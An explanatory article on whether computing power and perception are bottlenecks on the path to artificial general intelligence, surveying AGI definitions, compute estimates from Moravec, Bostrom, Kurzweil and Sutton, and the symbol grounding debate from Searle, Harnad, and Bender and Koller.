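# Computing power and perception as bottlenecks on the path to artificial general intelligence

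## What counts as a bottleneck, and the terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, rather than at a single one such as chess. People have long named two requirements that may stand between present AI and AGI. The machine may need to do as much computation as a human brain, or far more while it is learning. It may also need to perceive the world, so that the symbols it handles connect with the things they represent. Whether either requirement holds AGI back depends on how one defines AGI and perception, and on how one counts computation.

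### What AGI means, and whether physical work counts

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in early 2026, but she conceded that the term is vague and that she tries to avoid it. Plumbing and nursing, for example, are economically valuable, and the definition leaves open whether a system that can do neither could still outperform people at "most" work.

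Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead describes AGI as able to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who consider the concept of AGI misconceived, note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately exclude such tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. Their standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten abilities worth ten points each, drawn from the theory behind modern intelligence tests. Seeing and hearing are two of the ten, but motor skills and touch are excluded because the aim is to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors. This is about as precise as definitions of AGI get, though *Definitional alignment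 before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the competing definitions, finds one remaining ambiguity about whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

Forecasters also disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, likewise counts only "purely cognitive labor". Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, includes general robotic capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the Metaculus definition too strict, since robotics lags behind, and also too lax, since a machine could meet it and still be unable to do most remote office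 jobs. Cotra's preferred milestone requires far more physical ability. It is a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and growing if every human died, which means robots that repair power stations, mine quartz and build chip factories.

The question about perception depends on whether AGI must do physical work or only cognitive work. If physical work counts, the system has to turn camera images and signals from its joints into movement, quickly and reliably, so perception is required by definition and the only dispute is how hard it is. If only cognitive work counts, a system needs to perceive the physical world only if it cannot learn to reason, plan and understand language otherwise. Whether it can learn these things without perception is an empirical question about how minds work.

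Whether AGI must perform physical tasks also affects how much computing power it needs. A human brain spends part of its capacity on balance and grip, so anyone using the brain to estimate the needs of a purely cognitive AGI could argue for a lower figure. Physical tasks can also require faster computation. A robot catching a falling cup must finish its calculation before the cup hits the floor, while a program that drafts contracts can take another minute. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition adds a limit on cost, at most five times that of the equivalent human labour. Under that definition, a system that could do every office job at ten times the cost of the staff would not qualify, though cheaper computation alone might make it AGI.

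### How a network learns by prediction

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one on text, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the details for the model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That model had a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and each became a list of 1,024 numbers.

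Given the words "the cup rolled off the table and", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the original text supplies the right answer. The training software measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the 2017 case the developers repeated this 300,000 times, with 25,000 tokens at each step. Because the text supplies the answers, nobody has to label it, so developers can train on enormous quantities of it. As the error falls, the parameters come to reflect something about what cups do, or at least about what people write about cups. Much of the argument over perception is about how much those two things differ.

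A text-only model takes in and produces only text tokens. A multimodal model also trains on images, sound or video. Often, software cuts a picture into small patches, or a recording into short slices, and converts them into tokens that pass through the same network as the words. This material also gives developers more data for training large models. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training.

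Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for two OpenAI models show how recently AI models gained vision and hearing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, with no points for vision or hearing. GPT-5, from 2025, which accepts images and speech as well as text, scored 57, including four out of ten for vision and six for hearing. Vision and hearing accounted for ten of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked. Long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information, accounted for another ten, because GPT-5 scored zero on it.

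Stronger models have followed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. In April 2026, the best result at an 80% success rate was an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. Such tasks require little vision and no physical manipulation, so the gain represents much more progress towards AGI under a cognitive definition than under a physical one.

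### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. The two differ as litres differ from litres per minute, but people often confuse them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes training compute in a footnote as operations per second, which is a unit of speed. Language models drafted this RAND study, and the named researchers checked it.

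Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a system by learning. Running compute is the number of operations per second that the finished system needs in order to work. Training compute can be estimated from chip speed and training time, as in one of Epoch AI's examples. OpenAI trained its image model ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumes that they reached 30% of that speed. Multiplying the top speed by 0.3, by 2,500 days and by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

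When the size of the model and the amount of data are known, there is a shorter way:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards to assign the error costs about twice as much again, or four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

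6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European Commission uses a similar calculation. In one example from its guidance, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure the rule gives. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, with an exception for specialised systems. The training compute of the model with 100 billion parameters is sixty times that threshold.

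Running the model takes far less computation. Without the backward pass, each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP here. At 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads, the running compute is 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that pace, one copy would take about 19,000 years to use as many operations as its training did. Hardware that could complete the training in a hundred days could afterwards run roughly 70,000 copies at once, if it were equally efficient at both tasks. The question "how much computation does AGI need?" therefore has two answers, which may be very different. A comparison with the speed of the brain is directly relevant to running compute, but applies to training compute only with further assumptions about how long the system must learn and from what.

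The rule applies only to dense networks, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many newer models are sparse. They send each token through only a few of their separate blocks of parameters, called experts, so only the active parameters count. Companies also keep many of the inputs to the calculation secret. Epoch AI classes its figure for GPT-4 as speculative, a label that allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction. A raw count of operations also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, the same chips can do twice as much, so researchers also use effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

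### Three things that go by the name of perception

Perception in the weakest sense is receiving sensor data. A camera that only records to a disk does this, and a multimodal model does at least this much.

In a richer sense, perception requires representations that track the world, meaning internal states that change as things outside the system change. If a ball rolls behind a box and something inside the system still corresponds to the ball and its likely position, the system has such a representation. A system can have sensors and still lack these representations. One of the main points in dispute is whether a system can acquire them without sensors, by training on text alone.

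Perception can also be part of action, where what the system does changes what it receives next. A thermostat is a minimal example, with hardly any representation, and a robot hand that adjusts its grip as a glass begins to slip is a full one. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, call this the perception-action loop and point out that it needs no body. For example, a program that edits a file, reads the resulting error message and edits the file again is sensing and acting in a digital environment.

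The title of Ma and Narayanan's paper contains two terms essential to the debate, grounding and embodiment. Grounding is the connection that makes a system's symbols refer to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Embodiment is having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts, although Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for presence in the physical world. They grant that a body may be necessary for physical intuition but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That argument works if AGI is defined by cognitive work, but someone who also counts physical work, such as plumbing, has no reason to accept it.

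### Ingredients and bottlenecks

AGI will need electricity, data, chips and people who know how to build it. These are ingredients, meaning that the finished system cannot do without them. A bottleneck is an ingredient that is still lacking and would delay AGI even if every other requirement were met. Cameras and microphones are ingredients of a machine that sees and hears, but they are cheap and plentiful, so they are not a bottleneck. If perception is a bottleneck, the shortfall must lie in how the machine represents what it senses or in how it links perception to action.

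Chips can go from being a bottleneck to being only an ingredient. Epoch AI describes a "latency wall" in training, a point past which extra chips no longer shorten the run because larger models need more operations that must happen in sequence. Training still needs chips at that point, but the time each step takes limits how fast it can finish.

Two complications make this test hard to apply. First, requirements can substitute for one another. A better algorithm can make up for a shortage of chips, and learning from video takes so much computation that an apparent lack of perception may partly be a lack of computing power. Second, the answer depends on what is being delayed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. A shortage of computing power to run AGI could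 delay deployment for years after the first AGI worked in a laboratory.

There are four competing views about what the bottleneck is. One is that computing power sets the date, because software will soon follow once hardware reaches roughly the brain's capacity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in 1998. Another is that contact with the world is a separate requirement that no amount of computation can replace, because symbols that refer only to other symbols never acquire a meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Others disagree and hold that recorded data is enough, because the text, pictures and video people have already produced contain enough information about the world for a model to learn from. Still others hold that the missing piece is a learning method, which neither more chips nor more sensors would supply.

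Few people fit neatly under one heading. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, is the best-known advocate of a new learning method, which trains a system to predict how the world will develop rather than the next token. But Sarma and colleagues report that he also faults language models for lacking sensory grounding, as do those who think contact with the world is the obstacle.

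## The view that computing power sets the date

Those who think computing power sets the date claim that software tends to follow soon after the hardware that can run it, so the growth of hardware is the best guide to when AGI will arrive. They do not claim that a fast enough machine would begin to think by itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

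Moravec came to this view as a student in the early 1970s, when the mainframe he worked on was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly counted as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins."

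The main evidence for Moravec's view is the history of AI before and after 1990. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, roughly comparable to a FLOP. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because laboratories with shrinking budgets moved from supercomputers costing millions to workstations costing $10,000. AI made little progress in those years. After 1990 the power per program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During that period programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across the country. Moravec (1998) concluded in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster machines.

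The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, suspected that Moravec's sample was biased. Progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition had kept pace with hardware, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge that faster hardware would not supply. Moravec replied that most human know-how is unconscious, and that matching it takes both enormous speed and a vast store of knowledge.

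Moravec also conceded that if a few researchers received huge machines overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. In his rough model, written in reply to Hanson, a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in twenty years. Ten researchers who spent the same total budget on supercomputers would have fast enough machines in fourteen years, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to make use of them. His view that computing power sets the pace therefore assumes that enough people are experimenting with it.

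### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how much computing speed a mind needs, Moravec wanted a way to convert amounts of nerve tissue into amounts of computation. He based the conversion on computer vision, his own field, where thirty years of work had shown roughly what programs could do at each level of speed.

| Speed | What a vision program can do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
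| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Keep a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last entry was a projection. Programs could already pick objects out of a bin, but they took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. A machine a thousand times faster would take under four seconds.

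The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does more than record light. Its circuits detect edges and movement at about a million points in the image, and it reports the results to the brain about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

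The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain comes to

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he thought too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that efficient programs could reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together without simulating what happens inside the group.

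Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, in which case the close match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match hardly tests the estimate.

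The step from the retina to the brain is also weak. Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the paper, pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. The result also depends on the measure used for scaling. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the result rose tenfold. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation". Joseph Carlsmith later weighed this method against several others in his review of brain estimates.

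Moravec's yardstick for thought was thus a task of perception. He chose it partly because scientists understand the retina well, but he also believed that machines fell furthest short in perception. People find arithmetic hard and seeing easy, and for computers it is the other way round, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, and his April 2000 article *Ripples and Puddles* said this alone was enough to overwhelm past and then-current computers. On this view, the perception bottleneck is part of the computing bottleneck, and is where a shortage of computing power shows first.

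Moravec accepted part of the case for grounding. He wrote in 2000 that the symbols in a medical diagnosis program mean nothing until a person interprets them. He expected robots with about 5 million MIPS to solve this problem by running simulations of their surroundings, which would connect descriptions with physical things. But he thought developing the simulators would take thousands of programmers and many robots gathering experience, so faster chips would not be enough on their own.

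His date depended on price. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass 100 million within about a decade. But he saw no reason for anyone to use a $20 million machine to do the work of one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach the necessary speed before 2030, based on the trend in prices since 1900.

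### Counting synapses: Bostrom and Kurzweil

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and worked out an upper bound by counting signals. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. His inputs give

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second,

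which he states as 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to rise above the noise. If many neurons carry the same message, a computer needs to handle it only once.

Bostrom calculated the dates from the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and an assumed doubling every 12 or 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes six doublings, which he expected between 2004 and 2008. He expected computers to reach the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Those later dates fit the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, better than the rounded one. The unrounded figure is a little over 17 doublings away, and 17 doublings at 18 months each lead from the end of 1997 to about 2024. He added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for their own machines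 with this speed.

Bostrom thought that a machine modelled on the brain would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure, and "a rich flux of sensory input", as well as speed. He considered the initial structure the serious problem, but thought sensory input could be "easily provided even with present technology" through cameras, microphones and touch sensors, with robot limbs and a speaker if the machine had to interact.

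Bostrom still considered the senses important. He hoped that programmers would have little to design by hand, and he based this hope on evidence that sensory input shapes the cortex. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual connections into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, and that region became sensitive to visual features. If general-purpose tissue can learn to see because it receives images, a general-purpose program might do the same. Bostrom could call the input easy because he counted only the delivery of sensor data. He left the harder part of perception, turning that data into representations that track the world, to the learning rules. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about those rules and the initial structure by 2012.

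In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of count with different inputs. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, lowered the figure for the brain to 10¹⁶ but kept the date at 2023.

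The unchanged date illustrates a strength of the argument. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by little more than three years. If doubling takes two years, the same error shifts it by almost seven, so the forecast is robust to such errors only while hardware keeps improving quickly. Kurzweil also assumed that neural network calculations would cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones, which by itself made his dates about six years earlier.

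### General methods and better perception

Today's version of the argument rests less on the brain. *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), draws it from seventy years of AI research. Researchers usually plan as if the amount of computation will stay the same, so they improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the handcrafted ones. Sutton names two such methods: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

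Two of his cases are games. Deep Blue won at chess by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game, and about twenty years later programs mastered Go by combining search with learning from self-play. His other two cases are about perception. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs searched for edges or simple shapes, but neural networks that learned, with very little built-in knowledge of images, later replaced them. If the pattern holds, a system with a general learning method will see better as its computation grows, without anyone needing a separate theory of seeing.

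Sutton's history also casts doubt on Moravec's estimate that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The estimate relies on a hand-written edge detector that needs about 100 instructions, the kind of program Sutton lists among the discarded methods. Moravec knew that such code got the most out of slow machines. A system that has to learn the same task may need many more operations, so his estimate could be too low.

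Hanson's complaint about biased samples also applies to Sutton, who picked his cases after he knew their outcomes. But one development Sutton mentions partly answers Hanson. Statistics and computation gradually came to dominate language processing, a field where researchers had long thought that knowledge was the limit. Once a program can learn from text, extra computation lets it acquire knowledge that people once had to type in.

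A program with more computing power still needs something to learn from. A Go program can generate its own games because the rules are complete and a computer can apply them exactly, whereas a program learning about the physical world needs recordings, a simulator or a robot. Sutton recommends which methods to pursue, but he doesn't say how much computation would be enough and, unlike the older estimates, he gives no date for its arrival.

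### What happened when the machines arrived

By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Bostrom noted in a postscript that this exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. He explained that he had only meant to outline a case for it, and that one could also outline a case against it. The strongest systems now reach speeds on the scale of exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second), according to RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). That exceeds Bostrom's upper bound as well, and is four times even the unrounded product. Yet Kurzweil still places human-level AI in the future, around 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia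 egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

Moravec's dates had slipped before. In the 1970s, he wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the millionfold gap between computers and brains could close in ten years. His estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain then rose from 10¹² to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, and his expected date moved to about 2030. He attributes much of the delay to money, because the early dates assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded.

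Proponents have three replies to the missing breakthrough, and Moravec's forecast included the one about cost from the start. He had predicted that supercomputers would reach the speed of the brain first and that nobody would use them for AI, so the events of 2005 do not contradict his forecast. The commentator David Villa objected in 1998 that $20 million would be a fair price just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec answered that the real cost would be hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it.

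Limited access to powerful computers is a related explanation. Moravec noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, but that none was available for robotics. Seegrid, a company building self-navigating vehicles, was working with about 10⁹, which by his numbers is the brainpower of a guppy. This explanation holds for 2005 but not for much longer. The processor OpenAI used to train ImageGPT had a top speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a single chip available to AI researchers exceeded, on paper, Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

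Kurzweil had always called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he told Edge in *The Singularity* that the software was the more controversial half of his forecast. This is a fair reply to the objection that software is also needed, but it weakens the claim that computing power sets the date. If software develops on a different schedule, hardware determines only the earliest possible date. Włodzisław Duch made this point in his comment on Moravec's paper, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform and had produced little.

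For computing power to set the actual date, plentiful hardware must also make the software easier to find. The history of neural networks partly supports this. In 1998 Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to assign the error, could lead to human-level AI. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose dramatically with size. He also could not see where a detailed correction for every output would come from outside narrow tasks. Today's language models train by backpropagation. Faster hardware did much to overcome the problem of long training times. Finding the corrections took an idea that more chips would not have supplied, which was to have the model predict the next token, since the text itself contains the right answer.

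### From running a mind to training one

The brain estimates above all describe running compute, but a machine that starts with no knowledge also needs compute to learn. If its operations are counted as FLOP, Blue Gene/L had the raw speed in 2005 to run about 26 copies of the earlier example model with 100 billion parameters. Training that model once would have taken it more than 700 years at full speed. A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations per second could finish in about seventy days.

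Such a model is not AGI, but the comparison provides the hardware view's best explanation of why AGI did not arrive in 2005. On the lower estimate, computers were by then fast enough to run a mind but far too slow to produce one by learning.

Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine. For a robot with a human-scale computer, the training machine would run at 10¹⁷ instructions per second. In a year it would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, half of what the example model takes. But he based his forecast of when human-level machines would arrive on the computer inside the robot and left out the one in the factory.

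Bostrom had pictured a machine that would learn as a child does, from the adults and objects around it. If it learned as much as a child from the same experience, a computer fast enough for it to think would also be fast enough for it to learn. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, it would have to learn for a thousand times as long as a child or run on a computer a thousand times as fast. The forecast therefore now depends on how much learning AGI requires. Researchers have tried to estimate this with biological anchors, which are amounts of computation found in nature, such as the total a brain performs while a person grows up.

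The change makes the hardware view more plausible but harder to test. Without an independent estimate of how much training is enough, someone can keep explaining each disappointment by a need for more training. The change also affects the cost of using the sensory input that Bostrom considered easy to provide, since video that costs almost nothing to record can be very expensive to train on.

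## The view that an AI needs contact with the world

Some people think an AI cut off from the world would lack something that extra chips cannot replace, whereas forecasts based on hardware treat sensory input as just another source of data. People who hold this view often combine four claims: symbols learned only from other symbols refer to nothing, text omits most of what the senses deliver, the way language models learn does not suit sensor data, and intelligence grows out of acting in the world through a body, not merely watching it. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and they call for different remedies. For example, captioned photographs might be enough to give words a meaning, but they would not give a machine practice at acting.

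### Meaning

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more sheets, and a rulebook in English tells him which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. The sheets contain a story about a man in a restaurant and questions about it. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the sheets mention a hamburger. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

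One response, which Searle calls the robot reply, is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. The idea is that a symbol gets its meaning from causal connections with the thing it stands for, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Searle answered by imagining himself and the room inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this and goes on following the rulebook, so the sense organs supply "just more Chinese," in the wording of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025).

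The Chinese room is therefore awkward support for the view that an AI needs contact with the world, because if Searle is right, adding cameras to a program doesn't make it understand. He thought a machine could understand, since the brain is one, but only if it had the brain's causal powers. Nor is his argument evidence of a bottleneck, because the room answers every question perfectly. It lacks understanding but no ability, and a system could meet any performance-based definition of AGI while understanding nothing in his sense. For the same reason, no behaviour could refute him. He agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he thought they should stop once they learned that a program explained the behaviour. Evidence against him would have to come from the study of brains, such as a demonstration that human understanding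 depends only on the computation neurons perform and not on what they are made of, though it is hard to say what experiment could show that.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990 is more useful here because he thought it had a solution. He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) reports that Harnad considered the meaning in Searle's room "parasitic" on what the Chinese speaker outside knows. His example was learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. The learner looks up a word, finds a definition in unknown characters, looks those up, and finds more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary like a code. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the harder case of learning Chinese this way as a first language, where every definition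 leads to another definition and never to an actual thing, such as a horse.

Harnad's remedy was to ground a small set of words in the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of representation he thought this required. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what an object projects onto the sense organs, such as the outline of a horse on the retina, and lets the system tell things apart. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else, which lets the system identify a horse. The word "horse" then attaches to that category. Once enough words are grounded this way, the system can define others by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and identify the first zebra she sees.

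On this account, most of a vocabulary can be learned from text, and only a base set of words must be learned through the senses. Neural networks that identify objects in photographs already do much of what Harnad wanted from categorical representations. Searle's answer to the robot reply does not clearly apply to these networks. In his robot, the camera images are converted into Chinese characters before they reach the man in the room, so the step Harnad cared about happens outside the room. The networks instead receive a grid of pixel values, which still preserves the shape of a photographed horse.

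*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, in which programmers write the symbols and rules by hand. Language models instead work with lists of numbers that they learn. But a model that learned only from text is still in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020, and unlike Searle, they predicted that the lack of meaning would limit what a system can do.

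Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding means recovering i from e. A model trained only on text gets many examples of e and none of i, so in their view it has nothing to learn the relation from.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well.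 Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus, which could not pick out a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. A may accept the reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what the words refer to.

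Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not help the octopus, because people keep finding new things to say and it would need to memorise infinitely many replies. They also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never shown what any program outputs. They think it is as unfair to expect a model trained on English text alone to know what English refers to as it is to ask the Java model to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that list an input with the output it should produce. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests could learn from them, but they counted the tests as partial grounding.

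Bender and Koller also gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice on such questions. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists at Brown University accept that language models have by many measures passed Turing's test of conversation, though they do not consider the models intelligent. This counts against the prediction that the octopus would give itself away, but it does not settle the matter, because many current models also train on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers, which Bender and Koller could count as grounding.

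They describe a cleaner test themselves, in which a model trains on English text and on photographs with no link between the two, then sees a picture and has to say how many of the dogs are jumping. If it answered such questions reliably, their thesis would be false. They also consider another possible counterexample, models that translate between two languages after training on each separately, without any paired sentences. They write that if such models matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their thesis, or else it would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. The second option weakens the thesis, since anyone could say of each new success that it does not require understanding.

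Even if an AI does need contact with the world, this may not delay AGI by much. Bender and Koller grant that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other records of what people are talking about, to the extent that those records show what the speakers intend. Developers already have many such records.

### Information

A system could know what its words refer to and still know too little about the things themselves. People write down what they think is worth telling others, and they seldom describe how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, or how a wet plate feels as it starts to slip. In *From language models to world models*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, calls what language models learn from text an "encyclopaedic understanding". A model can describe how to drive a car without properly understanding friction. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at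 RAISE* (2026) reports LeCun's claim that a four-year-old has already seen as much data as the biggest language models train on.

The volume of sensory data alone is weak evidence that an AI needs contact with the world, because a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, while a page of physics can condense centuries of observation. The view depends on the stronger claim that text omits something general intelligence requires, and that a system cannot infer it from what the text contains.

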